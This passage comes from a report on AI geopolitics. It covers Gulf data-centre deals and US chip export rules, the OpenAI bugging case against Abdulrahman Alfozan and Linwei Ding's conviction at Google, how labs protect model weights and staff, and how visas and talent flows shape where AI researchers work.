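Smith told Reuters that a second phase of the deal could involve exporting model weights. Nobody could yet encrypt weights while a model was running, so Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data centre with restricted entry. By November 2025 Microsoft was using chips in the UAE to provide models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so some weights are probably already in the country, in Microsoft's own data centres.

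Microsoft expects to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE from 2023 to 2029, including the G42 stake. Under the Biden administration, Microsoft installed chips there equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 processors. In September 2025, the Trump administration licensed chips equivalent to another 60,400 A100s.

### Stargate UAE

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025 for the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, which G42 would lead with American partners. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster named after the American data centre venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest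 in Stargate's American sites in return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026).

In December 2026 Khazna, G42's data centre company, announced that it had finished two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The site was then entering commissioning, when engineers test the equipment before customers use it. The 200 megawatts are 4 percent of the campus's planned capacity.

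### Humain

Saudi Arabia launched an AI company, Humain, in the same week of May 2025. The kingdom's Public Investment Fund owns 51 percent and the state oil company Aramco owns 49 percent. Humain plans to reach 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026), although the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September that the company's plans exceeded 6 gigawatts.

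The Saudi company Humain announced a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI in November 2025. The following February, it said it had invested $3 billion in xAI, which SpaceX was taking over. Humain is also working with the chipmaker AMD and the network company Cisco (Combs, *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, 2026). In October, Humain and Nvidia agreed on another 84 megawatts, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). The cloud company Nebius became the first customer for Humain's campus at Neom, the planned city on the Red Sea (Arab News, *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*, 2026).

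Construction has gone more slowly than dealmaking. *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* and *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (both MEED, 2026) give the stages of the two Saudi sites below.

| Project | Power planned | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, including Stargate UAE | 5,000 MW | First 200 MW built, now in testing |
| Humain and DataVolt at Oxagon, Neom | 1,500 MW | Work begun on the first 100 MW |
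| Humain's Al-Saad site, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option to expand to 200 MW | Humain was seeking a builder in October |
| Humain's expanded deal with Nvidia | 84 MW | Announced in October |

None of these projects is known to be serving customers yet, though Humain received at least some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in December 2025, and government services were reportedly using them. Its first American licence covered enough chips for about 100 megawatts, so Humain is probably running far less than a gigawatt.

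In November 2026 Humain borrowed up to $667 million from the state's National Infrastructure Fund. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) breaks this down into $293 million for chips drawing about 25 megawatts and $373 million for grid connections that could carry up to a gigawatt. The investment firm thinks Humain is betting that electricity connections will become scarcer than chips. Another reason to build the grid connections first is that substations last for decades, while chips soon become outdated. At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion a gigawatt, Humain's 3-gigawatt target would cost about $90 billion, so these loans would cover less than 1 percent of it.

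### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that showed a map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses American troops.

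Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the campus plan. It would probably build a network of data centres across the country instead of a single ten-square-mile site, with interceptors, jamming equipment and some buildings underground. Officials were considering putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. Both accounts could be true, because the sources expected the first gigawatt to go ahead at the original site with extra protection.

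The war also weakened the business case for building data centres in the UAE. Just Security's analysis assumed a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5 percent of the investment each year. These assumptions are fairly mild for a country within range of Iranian missiles, but under them a data centre in the UAE would still probably earn less than one in the United States. The delay alone would turn the UAE's two-month lead into a four-month lag, and insurance on a $30 billion cluster would cost $150 million a year.

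### MGX and what shareholders can decide

Abu Dhabi set up the investment fund MGX in 2024, with G42 and the state fund Mubadala as founding partners and Sheikh Tahnoun as chairman. MGX took part in funding rounds at OpenAI ($6.6 billion, October 2024), xAI ($6 billion, December 2024) and Anthropic ($30 billion, February 2026). The announcements gave the total for each round but not MGX's share. MGX was also an initial investor in the American Stargate venture. More recently, it put more money into a data centre near Paris whose main customer is the French developer Mistral. Just Security interprets that investment as an attempt to keep options outside the American and Chinese systems.

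A small shareholder gets a share of the company's value, some financial information and usually a vote on a few matters, such as a merger. It can't order the developer to hand over weights, release a model or build in Abu Dhabi. Outside shareholders have even less power at OpenAI, where a non-profit foundation appoints the directors, at Anthropic, where a trust with no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board, and at xAI, which Elon Musk controls through SpaceX.

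American investment review adds another limit. The government can examine even a minority stake if it brings a board seat or access to technical secrets. Investors generally have to file in advance if the company makes critical technology that it would need a licence to export to them. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a July 2026 change in export rules could spare the Emirati government some of these filings, but apparently not its commercial companies.

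Investors have more influence when a developer needs their money again, as Dario Amodei pointed out in a memo to Anthropic's staff that WIRED published in July 2025. He said Anthropic would now seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, and admitted that this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Amodei had previously been wary of Gulf money. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on security grounds, CNBC reported, though a Mubadala company bought about $500 million of the shares.

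Amodei estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without it. He wanted purely financial investment and still opposed large training clusters in the Gulf. He acknowledged that the hope of further investment would give these governments some soft power over the company, and proposed to refuse any other demands. Refusing becomes harder once a company depends on the money. At Anthropic's 2026 valuation, $100 billion would buy roughly a tenth of the shares, which is too little for control, but few other investors could quickly replace that much money.

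### How Washington keeps a hold

Chip export licences gave the American government its strongest leverage. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. G42 had sought 100,000 a year, and Humain had announced plans for 600,000 over three years. The department reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to make the investments it had promised in the United States.

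Commerce eased the controls for the UAE on 10 July 2026. The rule, published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets buyers in the UAE obtain advanced chips without a licence if the recipient and all end users are on an approved list. The list includes Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic is not on the list, but it can rent computing power from Amazon or Google. MGX has to apply for licences, but Commerce intends to review its applications favourably. Saudi Arabia did not receive the same treatment, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026), so Humain still needs licences.

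The rule gives G42 and Core42 automatic approval only for deliveries within the UAE, leaves other restrictions on end users in place, and ends the approval on 6 April 2027. It is narrower than Just Security suggests in describing G42's new access as "near-unfettered" and saying the company could now buy millions of chips and build abroad as well as at home. The companies can keep their status by applying again or by becoming American companies before the approval ends, though the rule does not define what becoming American means. But the rule sets no limit on how many chips they may buy in the meantime and does not require them to return chips when the approval ends.

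Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. American courts and agencies could then put pressure on G42 directly, much as China used Manus's founders and Beijing firms to put pressure on Manus. The data centres would still be in the UAE, where Emirati police could enter them.

Washington has also sought American operators for Gulf data centres. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the campus's unveiling that American companies would run its data centres and manage the cloud services. An American operator can refuse a suspicious customer or shut down a model from abroad. The rules on where model weights may be stored are weaker, because the administration withdrew the 2025 rule that would have controlled their export. Developers can store weights in the Gulf unless a licence condition, a contract or a new order forbids it.

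Removing chip licences also removes the conditions attached to them. Just Security points out that those conditions limited Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres. Commerce's published opinions generally do not treat remote use as an export, so the ordinary rules may not restrict it. G42's agreement with Microsoft still bars Chinese firms from training models on Microsoft's technology, but it is a poor substitute for the licence conditions because it is a private contract and covers only one supplier.

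Reciprocal investment is the remaining source of leverage. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the UAE reaffirmed its promise to match its AI spending at home with investment in American AI infrastructure. This gives Emirati investors something to lose in a dispute with Washington. It also makes American data centres more dependent on Emirati money, so the UAE can put pressure on Washington too.

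### Keeping China out and handing leverage to the Gulf

Supporters of the deals argue that Gulf states will buy AI from someone, and that American suppliers are better for American security than Huawei. Tarun Chhabra, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, called Microsoft's investment in G42 a "positive development" for this reason, according to Lim (2024), in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*. The Trump administration added that the UAE had supported the American campaign against Iran. In May 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI, which had just become a partner in the campus, publicly praised the administration's Gulf deals as extremely smart and called their critics naive.

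G42's break with Huawei is good evidence for this argument, since the company gave up Chinese suppliers to get American chips. It is weaker evidence about other Emirati companies. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, published by the Washington research organisation CSIS, advises American officials to ask what the Emirati government is doing about these companies' links to China and to "proceed with caution".

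The critics include both Republicans and Democrats. Michael McCaul, the Republican who then chaired the House foreign affairs committee, feared in 2024 that Chinese spies could reach American technology through the UAE. According to Just Security, the United States gave up its oversight in July without getting new security commitments. Just Security also notes that the 2025 chip approvals came after Sheikh Tahnoun bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. The order of events gives reasonable grounds to doubt the official explanation, though it doesn't prove that the purchase influenced the approvals.

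Neither country's voters can remove its rulers, so a government that misused a model would face little pressure at home. A host government that stole a model could also make much more use of it than a rival state with only a few hundred chips, because seizing a data centre while the model was running there might give it both the weights and tens of thousands of chips. But it would then lose American chips, engineers and probably military protection, which the UAE badly needs while Iran is firing missiles at it. Quiet copying by an insider is therefore more likely than open seizure, and guards would not necessarily stop it.

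Gulf states' leverage over a developer depends on how much of the developer's compute they host. Anthropic's deal with Google alone was due to bring well over a gigawatt online in 2026, so losing 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would be a nuisance for a large American developer. Losing 5 gigawatts could stop it from serving many of its customers, which would give the host government more bargaining power in later negotiations.

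## The arrest of an OpenAI engineer and the guarding of laboratory staff

In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, and accused him of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. Saudi Arabia invests openly in American AI developers, and prosecutors have suggested that Alfozan may also have wanted to give its government OpenAI's secrets. However, they have charged him only with intercepting other people's conversations, or trying to. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027.

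### The recorder behind the television

Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025 after five years at Meta. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the recorder on about 30 September, covered in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. Its contents were encrypted. The company worked out that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. According to the criminal complaint, Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or join meetings there.

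OpenAI told Forlini (2026) that a specialist team found the device while sweeping the room for bugs (*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). The company then called the FBI. Investigators say that from 24 September, Alfozan used his wife's account with an unnamed chatbot to ask about building a recorder and encrypting its recordings. They also say he asked a workplace tool where executives held their meetings.

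According to the FBI, security cameras filmed him looking behind the television on 5 October, but the recorder was no longer there. At about the same time, he allegedly left a bag in another room with his wallet, identification and a second, similar recorder inside. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives 5 October as the day he planted the first recorder, which can't be right if OpenAI found it in September.

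Forlini calls the engineer's return to the room a continued breakdown in security. OpenAI said that before the arrest it had restricted his access to systems and parts of the office, placed him on leave and taken his equipment. It is unclear whether the company did this before or after 5 October. It may not have identified him by then, or investigators may have wanted to see who came back for the recorder.

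The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He had been due to fly to Riyadh three days later with his wife and baby son, on one-way tickets.

### What prosecutors charge and what they only allege

To convict Alfozan of interception, prosecutors don't have to show that he obtained a trade secret or worked for anyone else. The offence includes "endeavoring" to use a device, so a failed attempt to record can count. Federal law generally lets people record conversations they take part in, so it matters that he was not part of these meetings. The maximum sentence is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

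Prosecutors argued in an October court filing that his conduct was criminal whether he wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They added that the investigation might lead to more serious charges.

Most of the evidence about Saudi Arabia concerns WhatsApp messages. Prosecutors say that an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family tried several times to recruit Alfozan for an AI initiative in the kingdom and wrote that "Saudi needs you more" than the United States. Alfozan answered "100", slang for full agreement, but said he meant to stay at OpenAI until his shares vested, according to The Jerusalem Post's *FBI weighs espionage charges against OpenAI engineer over Saudi ties*. Their last known exchange was on 5 October, the day he allegedly went back for the recorder. The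 published messages contain a job offer but no request for OpenAI's secrets. The matching dates are suspicious but prove little without the text of that last exchange.

The plane tickets are also disputed. Prosecutors say the Saudi government paid for one-way tickets for Alfozan's wife and son, and that a Saudi military official booked them business-class seats to Qatar after the first flight was cancelled. The wife and son left soon after the arrest. The defence says the official is the wife's brother-in-law and used no military money, and that Alfozan often booked one-way flights. His wife left because of a visa problem and planned to return, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). The defence's explanation would account for the second booking but not for the Saudi government's alleged payment for the first.

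It is also unclear what, if anything, Alfozan took. In October OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reported that by late November prosecutors were alleging he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones. Prosecutors also said investigators had found dozens of recordings, with AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (Focal News, 2026) reported that at least one meeting involved representatives of a foreign government. Both accounts could be true, because a recording of executives contains no weights or source code. But if prosecutors can prove the recordings exist, the case extends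 well beyond the one bug that OpenAI found after two days.

One of Alfozan's lawyers called the accusations "wholly out of character" and said he was proud to work at OpenAI, according to *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* (Forlini, 2026).

### Bail and the trial date

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first refused bail on 19 October, partly because the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay any amount, which Tse compared to a blank cheque. Bail discourages defendants from fleeing because they would lose money, but they lose nothing if a government pays. A similar arrangement had failed in 2017, when a Saudi student whose bail the consulate had helped pay cut off an ankle monitor and returned to Saudi Arabia while awaiting trial over a teenager's death in Oregon.

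On 24 November, Tse changed course and ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. The defence had told the court that prosecutors admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrongly treating their investigation as complete. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Alfozan must put up half of the bond, and three old friends guarantee the rest. He must also wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

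The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* attributed his release to a lack of proof that he was spying for Saudi Arabia. That is a reason to let him await trial at home, but it doesn't clear him of the recording charge or prevent new charges. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody, and a hearing on their request was due on 3 December. His lawyer says he has obeyed every bail condition.

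*Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the judge, Vince Chhabria, set the January date after the defence asked for a speedy trial, and that he voiced concern that the defence was not receiving all the evidence it should. Prosecutors are contesting the defence's plan to review the evidence with Claude. The evidence could include private conversations among OpenAI's executives, and Claude's maker is one of OpenAI's main competitors.

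### The conviction of Linwei Ding

Chhabria also presided over the trial of Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer at Google. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Starting in 2022, he had uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips, the networking between them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer, but did not include the weights of a frontier model.

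According to prosecutors, Ding copied text from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid detection. While still employed at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. A colleague scanned his badge at the office while he was in China. Google found the uploads only in late 2023, after he had presented his company to investors in Beijing. At trial, the defence argued that Google had shared the documents too widely inside the company for them to be trade secrets.

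The laws in the two cases require different proof.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term per count | Ding | Alfozan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepting oral communications | Using a device, or trying to, to record others' private conversation without consent | 5 years | Not charged | Charged, pleaded not guilty |
| Theft of trade secrets | Taking a secret for someone else's economic benefit, knowing or intending that this would harm its owner | 10 years | Convicted on seven counts | Not charged |
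| Economic espionage | Taking a secret, knowing or intending that this would benefit a foreign government or its agent | 15 years | Convicted on seven counts | Not charged |

A person can commit economic espionage without a foreign government ordering or paying for the theft. In Ding's case, prosecutors pointed to his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote of helping China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. The scope of the offence also explains why the FBI is reportedly examining whether Alfozan gathered information to offer to Saudi Arabia without having been recruited. The Jerusalem Post, relaying the Wall Street Journal, attributes that description of the inquiry to a law enforcement official.

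Prosecutors in Ding's case could show the jury the files and when he had uploaded them. To bring a similar charge against Alfozan, prosecutors would have to identify a trade secret in what he recorded or copied and then prove whom he meant to benefit. The WhatsApp messages might help prove whom he meant to benefit, but an interest in a Saudi job does not by itself show that he intended to bring OpenAI's secrets with him.

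### How developers protect weights and conversations

Developers have built much of their security around model weights. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described more than a hundred security measures. No employee could access the weights without a second person's approval, and the company limited how fast data could leave the computers that held them. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte takes more than eleven days to copy, which gives a security team time to react. But Anthropic said these measures were not designed to stop the most sophisticated insiders.

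Limits of this kind do not stop someone from recording a conversation in a conference room. An hour of uncompressed speech takes up roughly a hundred megabytes, and a person can carry it out of the building on a memory card without using the network. The recording can still be valuable. Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that some of the industry's secrets were worth $100 million and consisted of a few lines of code.

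OpenAI has restricted what its staff may tell each other. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company limited sensitive projects to groups called "tents", and employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the tent before discussing the work. Like the compartments in the Manhattan Project, the tents can keep colleagues from solving each other's problems. OpenAI also introduced fingerprint checks for some rooms and kept some technology on computers cut off from outside networks.

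Some of the necessary expertise comes from intelligence agencies. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. The company has also advertised for investigators who specialise in threats from its own staff. Former intelligence officers know how foreign services approach people and what a bug sweep should look for. The sweep in September found a device that OpenAI called sophisticated and designed to evade detection. If the dozens of recordings exist, an earlier sweep would have been more effective.

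Google and OpenAI also tightened their vetting of staff and job applicants, the Financial Times reported in June 2024. A company can check an applicant's employment history and business interests, but it can't run a government security-clearance investigation. Alfozan, with degrees from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Berkeley and five years at Meta, would have looked like a safe choice. Ding joined Google in 2019, three years before the thefts began, so checks on current employees' outside jobs and unusual file transfers would have been far more useful against him than a stricter job interview.

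### Bodyguards and violent opponents of AI

Spies usually want to go unnoticed and have little reason to hurt a researcher who might be useful later, whereas violent opponents of AI want to stop the work or frighten the people doing it. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a man once associated with the protest group Stop AI reportedly threatened its employees. The company told staff to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with its logo. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's San Francisco home, and police soon arrested a suspect.

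Guards and locked doors help against such attacks but are much less useful against an employee with a valid badge. To guard against insiders, a developer needs access logs, bug sweeps and colleagues who report odd behaviour.

The companies pay for the guards, and the best public figures are for chief executives. Meta spent about $27 million in 2024 on protecting Mark Zuckerberg and his family, according to a Financial Times count, and Google's parent company spent about $8 million on Sundar Pichai. Listed companies have to disclose this spending for their top executives but not for ordinary researchers, so the cost of guarding researchers is mostly not public. Only part of the spending on Zuckerberg can have much to do with AI, because he has also run social networks for many years.

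In these cases the American government has investigated crimes but has not supplied escorts. A government escort could also monitor the researcher. The Army's guard for Enrico Fermi was there partly to listen to his conversations, and a foreign-born researcher today might reasonably wonder whom a bodyguard reports to. The same concern applies to a company's guard, though an employee can resign from the company.

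### Suspicion by nationality

American developers can't easily do without foreign researchers. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, compared with 37 percent in the United States. A laboratory that treated Chinese nationality as a warning sign would suspect a large share of its best researchers.

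It would also catch very few spies. Suppose a developer has 2,000 foreign employees, two of whom are stealing secrets. A screening method that detects 90 percent of thieves and wrongly flags only 5 percent of everyone else would flag about 100 innocent people and probably both thieves, so roughly 98 percent of the suspects would be innocent. Real screening is unlikely to be that accurate. Screening by nationality alone would flag all 2,000 and miss any American who sold secrets.

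Federal law also limits such screening. It generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and it protects green-card holders, refugees and people granted asylum from most discrimination based on citizenship. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that its checks for export-control compliance had discriminated against non-citizens. Alfozan is a permanent resident, according to The Jerusalem Post, so the deemed-export rules would not have restricted what OpenAI could tell him.

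Fear of discrimination can also make companies too cautious. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said that its personnel department had called his warnings about Chinese espionage racist. OpenAI denied that raising security concerns had led to his dismissal. Ding's conviction shows that the danger of espionage is real, and a company that could not discuss it openly would struggle to prevent further thefts.

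The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, gives some idea of the harm broad suspicion can do. It began as a campaign against economic espionage but also led to cases against academics over undisclosed Chinese ties, several of which collapsed. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. They found that 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, and many who had thought about leaving may stay. But even a few departures would matter to a frontier developer, because these are the people foreign governments most want to hire.

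Developers could avoid much of this by basing checks on an employee's job rather than nationality. Everyone who handles model weights or attends sensitive meetings, including Americans, would face the same monitoring and questions about outside work. This would cost more than monitoring one nationality, and some employees would resent it, but it would have covered both Ding and Alfozan without treating thousands of their compatriots as suspects.

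## Visas, grants and pay offered to individual researchers

Governments also compete for individual AI researchers, mostly with visas and research grants. Companies can pay them far more than governments do, so a government's most valuable offer is usually permission to enter and stay. The United States made that permission less reliable in 2025 and 2026, while China, Britain and the European Union tried to attract researchers who might be put off by the change. Most Chinese researchers already working in America have stayed, but a growing share of younger ones never leave China.

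### China's talent programmes and the K visa

In 2008 China began large-scale payments to scientists who returned home, through the Thousand Talents programme, which recruited more than 7,000 people within about a decade. Beijing stopped advertising the programme after American investigators began treating membership as a warning sign. Reuters reported in 2023 that a successor called Qiming offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. Another fund gives returning scientists under about 40 between 1 and 3 million yuan for research, but it normally requires three years of work abroad after a doctorate, so few new graduates qualify. Joining such a programme can also disqualify researchers from federal grants in America, where a 2022 law excludes members of "malign foreign talent" programmes.

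China's K visa, in force since 1 October 2025, is open to young foreign science and technology professionals with at least a bachelor's degree, according to the Shanghai government's *K visa launched to attract STEM talent* (2025). Times Higher Education's *China unveils new visa to lure young science and tech specialists* reported that applicants must have graduated from a "renowned" university or research institute, or work at one, but don't need a Chinese employer or host. The government had not specified an upper age limit, though similar schemes stop at 45.

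The K visa comes with no money. Officials described its purpose as exchanges, business and entrepreneurship, which leaves it unclear whether the visa covers ordinary jobs, although the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *China Launches New Visa Program to Attract Foreign Talent* says that it does. The foundation also reports doubts about the visa's appeal because of the language barrier and geopolitical tensions. China does not seem to have published how many K visas it has issued. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Straits Times, reports that China was still having trouble recruiting foreigners a year after the launch. The visa is also irrelevant to Chinese citizens abroad, the largest group that China wants to attract, because they don't need a visa to return.

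### British and European money

Britain set up its Global Talent Taskforce in June 2025 to approach leading researchers and entrepreneurs and help them move to the country. The government also created a £54 million Global Talent Fund, which is meant to cover relocation and research costs for 60 to 80 people over five years, or £675,000 to £900,000 each. Twelve universities and institutes choose the recruits, many of whom will work on subjects other than AI. Anthropic's planned London office would hold more than ten times as many people as the fund is meant to support.

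Britain's Global Talent visa probably matters more than the fund. Applicants need an approved award or an endorsement from a recognised body, but no job offer. The visa lasts up to five years, and holders can settle permanently after three to five. Almost 4,000 people across all fields received one in the year to June 2025. At the time, an applicant normally had to pay £5,941 in advance for the application fee and five years of the health surcharge.

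The EU's "Choose Europe" programme, which Ursula von der Leyen announced in May 2025, has €500 million for 2025 to 2027. It includes seven-year grants from the European Research Council. The council also doubled the extra funding that a scientist moving to Europe can request to start a laboratory, from €1 million to €2 million. This money could help a professor who needs equipment and students, but new graduates could not apply for the council's 2026 starting grants, which required at least two years since the doctorate. Each member state still decides whom to admit.

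### American visas and the $100,000 fee

Most foreign graduates who want a long-term job at an American company need an H-1B visa. Companies compete in a lottery for 85,000 new visas a year, but universities are exempt. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on certain new petitions, for people who would get their visas at a consulate abroad, as the National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026) explains. A Chinese student finishing at Stanford could therefore generally switch to an H-1B inside the country without the fee, while a company hiring a graduate straight from Tsinghua University in Beijing had to pay it.

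A federal judge in Massachusetts struck down the $100,000 H-1B visa fee on 8 June 2026, but by 12 June the government could charge it again while an appeals court considered the matter, according to the University of Michigan International Center's *$100,000 H-1B Fee Invalidated* (2026). On 24 July the appeals court refused to keep the fee in place during the appeal (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). Four days later the immigration agency confirmed that it would stop collecting the fee but would resume if it won the appeal. A court in Washington had found the fee lawful in December 2025, and that case is also on appeal, according to Visaserve's *The $100,000 H-1B Fee Is Blocked Again*.

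The administration proposed a replacement on 24 August. It would charge $103,265 for each new H-1B petition that counts towards the annual limit, according to Xinhua's *U.S. State Department pauses immigrant visa applications worldwide* (2026). Universities would be exempt, but companies hiring graduates already in the country might have to pay. The fee was still a proposal in late September.

The O-1 visa, for people of "extraordinary ability", has no lottery or annual limit, and the $100,000 fee never applied to it. Scientists without a major prize must meet at least three of eight criteria, which include high pay, important original work and judging the work of others. An AI researcher with a few well-cited papers who reviews for conferences may meet two. The State Department issued roughly 19,000 O-1 visas a year between 2022 and 2024, but that number includes artists and athletes. The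 visa lasts up to three years at first and can be renewed, but the holder depends on an employer or agent to file for it.

People of extraordinary ability can also apply for a green card without an employer, but applicants born in China have had to wait about three years because of per-country limits. In August 2026 the State Department paused immigrant visa applications at consulates worldwide, saying that its officers needed training. A July rule limited student visas to four years (Chen, *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*, 2026), which is shorter than many doctorates. A judge blocked the rule on 14 September, according to CGTN's *US judge blocks new stay limits for foreign students, journalists* (2026). American visas are still valuable, but applicants in 2026 could not predict the price or the rules a few months ahead.

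### Where conference authors work

The best long-running data cover authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers record where these authors took their first degree, as a rough measure of origin, and where they work now. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published the newest count in September 2026, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*. The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors, and Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of the authors through self-reported career histories on OpenReview, the conference's submission site. They used AI tools to process the histories, and people checked the results, according to Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*.

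The 2019 figures below come from an earlier sample of 675 authors, as reported in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025).

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

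Differences of a few points between estimates mean little, such as Sheehan and Zhuang putting the share working in the United States in 2022 at 42 percent rather than 46. But the trend is far too large to be an accident of sampling. The Economist found a similar trend in its own analysis, which put the share of authors who started in China at 29 percent in 2019 and 51 percent in 2025, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026).

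China got its lead by educating more researchers and keeping them. Graduates of Chinese universities who work in China make up about 39 percent of the 2025 sample (0.57 × 0.69), which is nearly all of the 41 percent who work there. Fewer than one in ten researchers in China took their first degree abroad, compared with about two-thirds in the United States. Graduates of American universities are 13 percent of the sample, and 89 percent of them stay. Europe keeps 60 percent of its graduates, though it has become slightly more attractive to work in since 2022.

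Carnegie Endowment researchers also counted 30 people of Chinese origin in America for every person of American origin in China, down from 46 in 2022. This ratio leaves out everyone who studied in America and then went home to China, the movement that worries American officials most, so it does not compare departures with returns.

The count is a better guide to who publishes than to who builds frontier models. Peking University replaced Google as the top-ranked institution in 2025, but the Financial Times reported that April that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back papers that might help competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic publish few conference papers for their size. An Economist analysis cited by 凤凰网 found that 15 percent of the people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. China now has the larger research community, but it may not have more of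 the few hundred people frontier developers most want to hire.

### The hundred who were already in America

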